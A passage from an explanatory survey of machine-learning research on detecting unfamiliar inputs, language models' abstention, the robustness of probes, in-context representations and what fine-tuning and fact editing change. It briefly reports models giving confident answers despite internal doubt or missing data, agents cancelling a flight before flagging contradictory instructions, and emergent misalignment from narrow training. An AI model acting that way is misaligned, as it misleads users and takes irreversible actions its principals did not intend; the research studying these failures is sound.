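Li and colleagues object to what detectors measure, because a classifier learns features that separate its own classes and its training doesn't require it to learn others. They trained a small image network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Dogs shared the features that set cats apart from aeroplanes and trucks, so the network's representations of cats and dogs overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

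Even if the representation contains useful differences, the detector may give them too little weight. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis score to the directions of activity that best distinguished a particular unfamiliar dataset, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one dataset made detection worse on others, and a developer cannot choose between them without knowing what unfamiliar inputs the model will receive.

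Logit-based scores measure uncertainty about the label, which can be high even for a familiar input. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label could be right. Li and colleagues found that these scores distinguished such photographs from images of new categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Unfamiliar inputs can also produce confident labels. When the threshold accepted 95% of familiar images, it also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 networks.

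The results for text were worse. BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was right on 96.3% of familiar examples, but the detectors missed more than 90% of examples from two other datasets. One of these, SNLI, has the same task with different sentences, so missing those examples may do little harm.

Li and colleagues also tested common remedies:

- **An extra class for "anything else".** A network learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It then put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice.
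- **Training on outliers.** Teaching a network to be unsure about a chosen set of unfamiliar images improved detection on most benchmarks. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed.
- **Measuring uncertainty about the model itself.** Bayesian methods and groups of networks estimate how far the data leave open which model is right. This uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, and in a test with three classes, detection got worse with more data.
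- **Larger models.** These helped slowly. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, familiar and unfamiliar images had overlapping features on a hard test. This left an error of more than 5% that no detector using those features could remove.

Another approach is to model the training distribution and flag improbable inputs. Li and colleagues show why this can fail, using an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives −2 and 2 the same score, although an input of −2 is much more likely to be familiar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives larger inputs lower probabilities and reaches 0.92, the best possible. The best ranking depends on how probable an input is among unfamiliar inputs compared with familiar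 ones, and the training data contain only familiar inputs.

These arguments count against a detector for every kind of unfamiliar input, but not against one for particular kinds that a developer can anticipate. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. They also argue that when an input's appearance changes only mildly, answering correctly is often better than raising an alarm. A fox in infrared needs no alarm if the network still labels it "fox". Uncertainty about the label can help decide when to raise an alarm, because it is closer to the chance of a mistake. It doesn't help with the tapir if the network confidently labels it a wild boar.

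### Do language models abstain when they should?

A chatbot has no fixed list of classes and can give a warning in its reply, so researchers test whether it abstains, for example by saying that it doesn't know or by pointing out what is missing from the question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question asks for the dose for a dog prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others have false premises, have no known answer or concern events after the model's training.

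Not all of these inputs are unfamiliar, since the question about the dog is ordinary apart from the missing number. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests unfamiliarity more directly by using invented concepts, and reports that models' behaviour on these reliably predicts their behaviour on rare real concepts.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked. The main measure was recall, which is how often a model abstained when it should have. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion weights made almost no difference.

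Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the models they were trained from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where such training usually helps. Letting one model reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems but left its abstention the same or worse. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written steps but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain.

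Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward favours definite answers. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so it should abstain when p is below 0.5. If wrong answers also earned 0, abstaining would never earn more than answering.

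Reinforcement learning can improve abstention if the reward allows for it. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a model with 3 billion weights for abstaining on unanswerable questions and identifying what was missing. The model improved substantially at both and still performed well on answerable questions.

Newer commercial models vary widely. On questions about facts that had recently changed, Pan and colleagues measured recall of 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% for GPT-5.2 and 20% for Gemini 3. The benchmark's labels depend on a cut-off date, though, so a newer model may know some answers that are labelled unknowable. More reasoning still does not seem to help. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested models on instructions for robots, the GPT-5.4 family abstained less often at higher reasoning effort.

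A failure to abstain can do more damage when a model can act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks for agents, which are models that use software tools. One task in each pair is safe to carry out, and the other contains a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask for clarification. An agent must handle both tasks correctly to get a pair right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, getting 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 was close behind.

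On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for abstention. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. In tasks where the reason to stop emerged partway through, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained more accurately than older ones, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at abstaining.

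Models also abstain more often when they have an explicit way to do so. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention with a system prompt that described when not to answer. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the data that models needed for a set of scientific tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models, still earned 85% of the credit for the original answers. When the researchers added an option to say that the data were insufficient, the model chose it in 59% of the runs without the data, and its credit fell to 37%. It never chose that option when the original data were present.

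### Do probes keep working under shift?

A model's internal activity may contain signs of uncertainty that do not affect its answer, so researchers have tried to detect them directly with probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes this activity as input and predicts, for instance, whether the answer is correct. But a probe, like the model, learns from a limited set of examples, so it can also be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

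Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly different from their training data. They measured how well each probe identified unreliable answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the best possible ranking. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a simple probe of a middle layer scored 0.63 on data like its training data. It scored 0.46 when trained on a varied mixture that excluded the test dataset, and 0.32 when trained only on one dataset for a different task. The probability that Llama assigned to its own answer scored 0.57 and needed no training.

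On long answers, the same probe's score fell from 0.32 on familiar data to between 0.03 and 0.12 on the rest. Llama's own probability was no better than chance there, so it was not a useful alternative to the probe.

New probes trained on the new data could perform well, so the activity still contained information about correctness, but the relationship between the two had changed. Probes that used middle layers and averaged over the whole answer were more robust than those that used the final layer or a single token. These choices often made little difference on familiar data, so a developer who tested only on familiar data could miss their importance. The decline was also smaller when a language model graded the answers, so part of the measured decline depends on the grading method.

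Other studies find similar weaknesses. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier probes for detecting true statements that failed on negated sentences, possibly because they had learned features that only correlate with truth. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations.

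Probes can remain useful under milder shifts. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a model has mixed up items in its prompt. With new vocabulary, new filler text or more interference, the probes still outperformed the models' own confidence in all six models tested, by an average of 0.10. A probe may work with new names in a familiar task, but developers can't assume it will work on a new task without testing it there.

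### What to do with an alarm

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. If the network abstains, the developer needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the network should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. An output probability above 0.8 is not enough, because it may be badly wrong on an unfamiliar input.

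If a person reviews each alarm, the reviewer's time limits how many alarms the system can raise. Someone who can check about 1,000 of the trail camera's 100,000 photographs needs the stricter threshold, which will miss half of the unfamiliar animals.

The total number of alarms can be a better guide to when to update the network than any single alarm. At the stricter threshold, the camera normally produces about 1,050 alarms per 100,000 photographs. If the number of unfamiliar animals rises from 100 to 1,000, the total rises to about 1,490. If the photographs were independent, the total would vary by only a few dozen by chance, so this increase would be clear evidence of a shift. About two-thirds of the alarms would still be false, and someone would have to identify the animals before the developer trained the network on them.

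Counting alarms does not help with familiar questions whose answers have changed, such as who the prime minister is. The developer has to check the model's answers to those questions against a current source.

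## Does a language model revise its concepts to fit the context?

A prompt that gives "strawberry" a new meaning doesn't change the model's weights, so any revision of the concept must happen in the activations the network computes from the prompt.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced the strawberry example in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They found that the model's activity often rearranges itself to fit a new meaning. Later researchers have questioned whether the model uses the new arrangement, and whether something much simpler than learning a concept could produce it.

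### Words on a grid

In their experiment, Park and colleagues gave common words new relationships unrelated to their meanings. They placed 16 words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. Each word's neighbours were the words directly above, below, left or right of it.

They then generated a random walk, which starts at one word and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen neighbour. The prompt lists the words in the order of the walk, for example "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", without mentioning a grid. It can run to more than a thousand words.

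The researchers gave this list to the open model Llama-3.1-8B, which had to predict the next word. They scored it by the total probability it gave to valid neighbours. If the only neighbours of "car" are "apple" and "bird", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, the score is 0.7.

They also recorded the network's activity. At a chosen layer, they averaged the activity for each word over its occurrences in the latest 50 tokens, which gave one list of numbers per word. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot each word by its position along two directions. The first is the direction along which the lists differ most. The second is at right angles to the first and accounts for as much of the remaining difference as possible.

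Early in the walk, the map has no obvious order. As the walk gets longer, the words at layer 26 (of 32) form a recognisable grid, with neighbours next to each other. The researchers also arranged words in a ring and used random pairs of neighbours as the prompt. At layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were fairly close together, as two fruits might be. By layer 26 they were on nearly opposite sides, matching their places in the ring. Smaller and differently trained Llama models and two of Google's Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

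Accuracy rises slowly at first, then much faster once the context passes a critical length, which is longer for larger grids. Park and colleagues compare this to percolation, in which adding random links between separate points abruptly joins most of them into one cluster. They call the analogy loose because their graphs are too small to test it properly.

### Dirichlet energy

A map can mislead, because it shows only two directions out of thousands. Park and colleagues therefore also measured how well the activity fits the grid, using a quantity called Dirichlet energy. It is the sum of the squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words:

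E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over all neighbouring pairs i and j,

where hᵢ is the average representation of word i. Low energy means that neighbours have similar representations.

Take a ring of four words in the order apple, bird, sand, math, and back to apple. Suppose their representations lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. Two words on the same side have a squared distance of 1, and two words at opposite corners have a squared distance of 2. If "bird" and "sand" have swapped corners, two of the four neighbouring pairs lie along diagonals:

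| Arrangement | apple–bird | bird–sand | sand–math | math–apple | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Right order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The squared distances between all six possible pairs add up to 8 in both cases. The energy is therefore 6 out of 8 in the wrong order and 4 out of 8 in the right one.

Energy also falls if the representations shrink. Halving the sides of the wrongly ordered square cuts its energy from 6 to 1.5 without putting any word in the right place. If all four representations were identical, the energy would be zero. Lepori and colleagues remove this effect of scale by dividing by the total. Park and colleagues repeated their analysis with standardised representations and got similar but noisier results.

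In Llama, the energy was lowest shortly before accuracy began to rise rapidly. Park and colleagues conclude that the model first infers the structure and can then make valid predictions. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but a single process could also have caused both changes without the predictions ever depending on the geometry.

### When the words already have an order

Unlike "apple" and "math", which have no obvious relationship for the grid to contradict, the days of the week have a familiar order. Earlier research had found that language models represent the days in a circle. Park and colleagues arranged the seven days in a shuffled order around a new ring and gave Llama random pairs of neighbouring days from it.

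The first two principal components, the directions with the most variation, still showed the days in their usual circle, in calendar order. The new ring appeared in the third and fourth components. When the researchers calculated the energy separately for each pair, they found the fall in the third and fourth.

Llama's answers changed more completely than its representations. It first predicted neighbours from the calendar, but the accuracy of these predictions dropped quickly as the pairs contradicted it. With enough pairs, it predicted neighbours from the new ring. A model can therefore use a new order while the old one remains the most prominent feature of its activity.

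If "strawberry" behaves in the same way, a prompt about the speaker would add a product meaning without removing the fruit meaning. That could be useful in a conversation about both the speaker and the fruit. But a researcher who looked only at the largest components might wrongly conclude that the prompt had changed nothing.

### Can the model use the new structure?

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models use the new structure. They ran three sizes of Gemma 3 and one other open model, OLMo 2 13B, on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

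One experiment changed only the position of the walk in the prompt. In the prefilled condition, the researchers put the walk at the start of the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the instruction condition, they put the walk in the user's message and asked for the next word, so a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer.

The models reliably gave a valid neighbour in the prefilled condition but did poorly in the instruction condition. Worse representations can't explain the difference, because the activity during the walk matched the grid or line about equally well in both conditions. Extending the context to 1,500 tokens did not help.

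A harder task, adaptive world modelling, requires the model to use the structure for something other than continuing the walk. The prompt contains the walk followed by several examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two steps below it. The model must then apply the rule to a new word. The prompt can't just say "two steps down", because the walk doesn't determine which way is down. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) points out that rotating or mirroring the grid changes what directions mean, though every word keeps the same neighbours.

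The open models did best on the four-by-four grid, where they reached about 40% for both one-step and two-step rules. Guessing can get close to this under a one-step rule, because the answer is always a neighbour of the new word and a model could pick any word that had appeared next to it in the walk. On a line of 16 words, one of the 15 possible questions has a single neighbour and the other 14 have two, so guessing is right (1 + 14 × ½)/15 = 53.3% of the time. Lepori and colleagues give guessing rates of 52.1% for the longer line, 33.3% for the four-by-four grid and 31.2% for the larger grid.

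This strategy fails for two-step rules because the answer is never a neighbour, but a model could instead guess a word that doesn't appear in the examples. Each of the 16 words in the four-by-four grid is either the start or the end of exactly one two-step move down. If the six examples in the prompt are all different, they use 12 of these words, leaving the new word and three others, one of which is the answer. A random guess among those three would be right a third of the time, so a score of 40% is weak evidence that a model used the grid.

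Some models scored above 75% on the four-by-four grid when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The models also had trouble when the prompt began with complete solved examples of the task, so they probably weren't just missing the connection between the walk and the rule.

Lepori and colleagues also tested four commercial reasoning models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some had partial success with one-step and two-step rules on lines, and many did much better than the open models. Their accuracy fell sharply on grids, but both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given explicit coordinates.

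The researchers could not examine the commercial models' internal activity, so they asked the two Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk. Both often, but not always, recognised a grid of the right size. The grading was lenient, since a description could pass with the words in the wrong places. Telling the models the size of the grid and what the examples meant improved their scores on the rule task, but not to 100%.

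Restricting written intermediate reasoning usually made Gemini 2.5 Pro less accurate, but switching it off sometimes made Flash much more accurate. Lepori and colleagues speculate that without it, Flash may have had to rely on its internal representations.

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* adapts the same task and reaches a more favourable conclusion, that demonstrations in the prompt lead models to use the world representations they form in context. It counts a structure as a world representation only if researchers can recover the structure from the model's activity and the structure contributes to the prediction. It tests that contribution by intervening on the representation and measuring how the prediction changes. Whether a representation is inert may therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

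### Could copying produce the map?

A model can continue a random walk on a grid without using a map of the grid. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the prompt, "bird" is a valid answer the next time "apple" appears, because consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours on the grid. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argues that Llama solves the task this way and that the map is a by-product.

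The explanation involves attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each token's representation. An induction head uses this information to find which tokens followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and makes the model more likely to predict those tokens next. Together they form an induction circuit, which copies pairs of tokens from the context.

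Arditi switched off the heads that behaved most like induction heads or previous-token heads. Llama's accuracy on the four-by-four grid fell from about 90% to about 40% without the top 32 induction heads, and to about 30% without the top 32 previous-token heads. Switching off 32 other heads chosen at random left accuracy at about 85%.

Switching off the previous-token heads also scrambled the map. But switching off the induction heads left the map intact, even though it cut accuracy by more than half. So a model can have a clear grid in its activity and still predict the next word poorly.

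The four-word ring shows how copying from predecessors can create a map. Suppose the original representations all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Every pair then has a squared distance of 2, so the energy is 8 out of a total of 12. Over a long prompt, each of a word's two neighbours precedes it about half the time. After averaging, the word's representation therefore contains the word itself plus half of each neighbour:

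apple′ = apple + ½ bird + ½ math

bird′ = bird + ½ apple + ½ sand

The difference between these two is ½ apple − ½ bird − ½ sand + ½ math, and its squared length is 4 × ¼ = 1. The same holds for every neighbouring pair, while opposite words keep a squared distance of 2. The energy is now 4 out of 8, and the four words form the correctly ordered square from the earlier example. One round of averaging produced the ring without any part of the process having to represent the ring as a whole.

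Arditi did the same for the four-by-four grid, using 16 random lists of 4,096 numbers. The original lists showed no structure, but combining each list with the average of its neighbours produced the grid. A map or a fall in energy is therefore not enough to show that a model has inferred a structure.

Park and colleagues had considered a simple version of this objection. They calculated how accurate a model would be if it could answer correctly as soon as it had encountered a word once. If the prompt draws randomly from n words, the probability that a particular word has appeared after l draws is

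p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ.

In 100 random draws from 50 words, the model has an 87% chance of encountering a given word at least once. If it needs to encounter the word twice, the chance is 60%. As the number of draws grew, Llama's accuracy on a 50-word ring and a 25-word grid rose slowly and then accelerated, which fits neither probability curve.

This only partly answers Arditi. It is evidence against perfect copying after one or two examples, but real induction circuits might copy more strongly as examples accumulate. On hexagonal grids, Llama was generally less accurate than the memorisation formula predicts. Park and colleagues take this as a sign of a different process, but there is little reason to think a model is doing something more sophisticated than simple copying when it performs worse than simple copying would.

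Arditi's account is incomplete too. Previous-token heads operate from the start of the prompt, so averaging alone doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words. The averaging model also leaves out most of what happens in a real network, and the analysis covers only the four-by-four grid.

### Evidence that the geometry has some effect

Changing the map affects the model's predictions, which suggests that the map is not purely a by-product. Park and colleagues tried to move a word to another word's position on the map by altering its first two principal components. On the grid, Llama's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new position 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Altering three components raised this to 68%. Park and colleagues describe the causal link as strong but incomplete.

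In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) removed three directions that contained most of the map. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions had almost no effect. The result comes from a small replication on a personal blog, using one arrangement of words. It suggests that copying heads are responsible for most of the model's accuracy on the task, and that they work partly by using the map.

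In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) placed the same 16 words on both a grid and a ring, then mixed segments of walks along each in one prompt. When the mixture was even, both shapes appeared in Llama's activity, in separate sets of directions. The researchers argue that copying would have produced a single blend. Their evidence for the separation comes mostly from plots, and they have not yet measured how closely the directions match each shape.

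They also took late-layer activity from a grid prompt and inserted it into a ring prompt that ended with the same word. The model's preference for grid neighbours transferred almost completely, even for pairs that never appeared in the ring prompt. But those pairs could have appeared in the grid prompt, so the inserted activity may have carried answers the model had already copied.

A gentler intervention, adding the average difference between grid and ring activity, recovered about 45% of the preference for the grid. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Normalised energy rose slightly as the ring emerged, from 0.785 to 0.828, although the researchers had expected it to fall. They conclude that copying and some representation of the wider structure probably operate together.

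### Straighter paths in some tasks

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, looked for a different sign of learning. As a network processes a sentence, the activity for successive tokens traces a path. If xₖ is the activity at token k, the step to the next token is vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, and the angle between consecutive steps is

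cₖ = arccos( (vₖ · vₖ₊₁) / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₖ₊₁‖) ).

An angle of 0° means the path continues straight ahead, and 90° means it makes a right-angled turn. The researchers average these angles and measure how much smaller the average is at a later layer than at the first, a reduction they call straightening. They hypothesize that a straighter path makes the next token easier to predict, because the network can extend the line.

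In Gemma 2 27B, the paths of the model's internal representations straightened much more in the middle layers for ordinary text than for the same text with its tokens shuffled. They also straightened for random walks on a six-by-six grid of words as the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, and the model increasingly favoured valid neighbours.

The researchers measured the model's performance on new five-word walks and found that including the exact walk earlier in the prompt made almost no difference. This is evidence against the model copying whole sequences, but not against it copying pairs of words, which the prompt would still have contained.

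In the other test, each position on a four-by-four grid had four related words instead of one, and the prompt never included certain pairs of words from neighbouring positions. The model still favoured those pairs when tested on them, which copying exact pairs cannot explain. But the words at each position had similar meanings, so a looser mechanism that copied what usually followed similar words might produce the same result.

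The pattern did not hold when the prompt gave examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital. The path became steadily straighter over the fixed text between question and answer ("A:"). Over the answers, it did not change consistently, although the researchers analysed only cases the model got right. With riddles, the path over the answer became less straight with more examples.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context, but they studied only Gemma 2. They also did not alter the paths to see whether the answers changed, so straightening may accompany good predictions without causing them. Straightening is also an unreliable test for learning, since a model can learn to answer correctly from examples without a straighter path.

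### Does any of this count as revising a concept?

The three tests of a revised concept were movement, use in other tasks and persistence. In graph tracing, representations clearly move, but averaging each word's representation with that of the preceding word would also move them, so the movement test needs a control. A researcher could place "apple" later in the same prompt, after a word that is not its neighbour on the grid, and check whether its representation still reflects the grid.

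Lepori and colleagues came close to running this control when they measured the activity for words inside the examples of the rule. The grid was fainter there than during the walk. Arditi's explanation predicts this, because the words in the examples no longer directly follow their neighbours. The fainter grid may also explain why the models struggled to apply the rule.

The evidence is mixed on whether models use the revised representation. Altering the geometry changes which word the model predicts next, so the representation has some effect during the walk, but open models rarely used it for another task. Arditi points to separate research in which examples in a prompt overrode a word's meaning in a way that affected the model's behaviour, so this weakness may not extend to every kind of context. The changes don't carry over to a new conversation, where the model again represents the days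 of the week in calendar order.

The "strawberry" announcement is easier than graph tracing in one important respect, because it states the new meaning outright, as a list of coordinates states the grid. An assistant that has to work out an unfamiliar company's structure from a long log of messages is more like the models given only the walk. A user who already knows the structure would do better to write it down for the assistant.

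## What does a weight update change inside a model?

Fine-tuning can make a new meaning last beyond one conversation, but the change can still be shallow. Training might build new internal structure for the "strawberry" speaker, or it might only redirect existing structure so that the word leads to a different output.

### What one training step does

For each weight w, the training algorithm computes a slope, which is how fast the loss L would rise if w increased. It then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

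w_new = w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With a weight of 0.500, a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001, the new weight is 0.498.

A step on one example also affects others. Suppose a layer multiplies the incoming activity x by a table of weights W. For a single token, the step changes the table by −ηδxᵀ, where δ lists the slope of the loss for each of the layer's outputs. The layer's output for a different input x′ therefore changes by

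−η (x · x′) δ.

The response to x′ also changes unless the two patterns of activity are at right angles, in which case x · x′ is zero. "Strawberry" in an advert for the speaker probably shares much of its early activity with "strawberry" in a jam recipe, so training on the advert can alter how the model handles the recipe.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds two thin tables of weights, B and A, to a layer, which then uses W + BA instead of its original weights, W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, A and B together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Each of the eight rows of A measures one direction of the incoming activity, and the matching column of B is the pattern that the layer adds in response, so the update can add only eight such links to that layer. Researchers can't tell from the arithmetic whether those links create a new concept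 or connect old ones, so they have to look inside trained networks.

### Fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing circuits

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which a model reads which object is in each of seven boxes and then has to say what one of them contains. Llama-7B got 66% right, compared with 14% for guessing. Two versions of it that were further trained to do arithmetic each got 82%, although neither was trained on the box task. One was trained with LoRA and the other by updating all the weights.

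Prakash and colleagues found 72 attention heads in the original model that could do the task alone, with the other heads' activity replaced by an average. These heads pass along the correct box's position in the text. The same 72 heads scored 73% in the LoRA version and 72% in the other fine-tuned version, while random sets of heads scored about zero. Copying the activity of these heads from a fine-tuned model into the original improved the original's performance. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning enhanced the old mechanism rather than replacing it.

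Fine-tuning may also have added something new. The original heads account for only about 40% of the gain from 66% to 82%. When the researchers searched the fine-tuned models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original 72. So training had brought in more components, though these may have done other jobs before.

### Comparing features before and after training

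A circuit study covers one task at a time, so researchers use a crosscoder for wider comparisons. A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to two models by learning one list of components for both. Each component has a single activation level for a given input, but a separate direction vector in each model's activity. If a component has a long vector in the fine-tuned model and none in the original, it looks like a concept that fine-tuning created.

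Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, applied this to Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. They score each component by

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)],

where d_chat and d_base are its directions in the two models. A score of 0.5 means that the component is equally strong in both, and 1 means that it appears only in the chat model.

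A score of 1 can be an artefact. The usual crosscoder's training penalises the length of every direction, so if a concept is weak in the original model, shrinking its direction to zero can give a lower training loss than representing it. The original model may also express the same concept through a combination of other components. Minder and colleagues checked for these artefacts by measuring how well each supposedly chat-only component could explain the original model's activity, and most of the 3,176 candidates failed the test of being chat-only.

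A crosscoder that drops the length penalty and keeps only the strongest components did much better. The chat-only components it found respond to things like false claims by the user, questions about the model's own experiences, and different kinds of harmful request. About 40% are active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. The researchers split the highest-scoring components into a more chat-specific half and a less chat-specific half, added each half separately to the original model's activity, and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. At the start of a reply, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the less specific half closed 6%.

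This is good evidence that chat training changed something specific. But Minder and colleagues say they cannot tell whether training built a new component or redirected an old one to become active in different situations. Over whole replies, the activity the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also carried at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the activity it captured.

Newer versions reserve part of the list for components that only one model has, as in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026). *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested a similar idea on ten models that researchers had deliberately given narrow behaviours. These included emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in general. The method found a relevant component in all ten models, while an earlier method did so for six. These are favourable cases, because *Narrow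 Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds that narrow training is unusually easy to detect. A company's routine update, which involves training on thousands of topics, could be much harder to interpret.

Training can also weaken features a model already has. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) uses a crosscoder to predict side effects of fine-tuning and of attempts to make models forget, and reports signs that features of the original model were gradually suppressed or removed.

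### Rewriting one fact

Knowledge editing is a more precise test, because the researcher chooses which fact to change and can work out in advance what else should change with it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, the best-known method.

ROME relies on an experiment to locate the fact. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They added noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored the original activity for one token at one layer at a time. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward part of the middle layers, which processes each token separately.

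Meng and colleagues treat one table W in that part of the network as a memory. It receives a key k, which represents the subject, and returns a value v, which carries facts about it. The edit then has three steps:

1. Average the key for "Space Needle" over 50 short random openings. Call it k*.
2. Search for a value v* that makes the model continue the prompt with "Paris", while keeping its continuations of "Space Needle is a" as they were.
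3. Change W so that it returns v* for k*, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

The last step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

C summarises which keys are common in ordinary text, so the edit can avoid disturbing them. For another key k, the output shifts by a fraction s of the correction, where s = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*). The output for k stays the same if s is 0, and moves by a tenth of the correction made for the Space Needle if s is 0.1. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

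### Who is married to the prime minister?

If the United Kingdom's prime minister changes from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,868 such tests, based on real changes between April 2021 and April 2023 in Wikidata, an online database of facts. It includes only cases where the model, GPT-J, could already recall every unedited fact needed for the new answer, which in this example is who Sunak's wife is.

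The results below are percentages. A model passed if it got any of three phrasings of the question right.

| Method | Recalls the edited fact | Answers the linked question | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (old answers) | – | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 19.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
| MEMIT | 100.0 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| MEND | 99.0 | 16.0 | 38.2 |

MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, and MEND trains a second network to convert ordinary training steps into edits. After ROME and MEMIT edits, the model always named the new prime minister but almost never named the spouse correctly. This makes sense because ROME searches for a v* that makes the model output "Rishi Sunak" after one type of prompt, without requiring that v* also work as an intermediate step in finding his wife. Having the model write out the steps helps because it can then process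 the printed name like any other text.

Zhong and colleagues also tested a system that leaves the weights unchanged. It stores the changes in external memory, splits each question into parts and checks every partial answer against the stored facts. With GPT-J, it answered 85.9% of the linked questions when the memory held one change, but only 30.7% when it held all 1,868. With the stronger GPT-3.5, it still answered 85.5% with the full memory, which suggests that much of the decline came from how GPT-J used the memory.

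*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 wrong answers from each of three models edited with ROME. Only 20% to 27% were the answer the model gave before the edit. The rest were evasions such as "unknown", wrong names or unrelated text.

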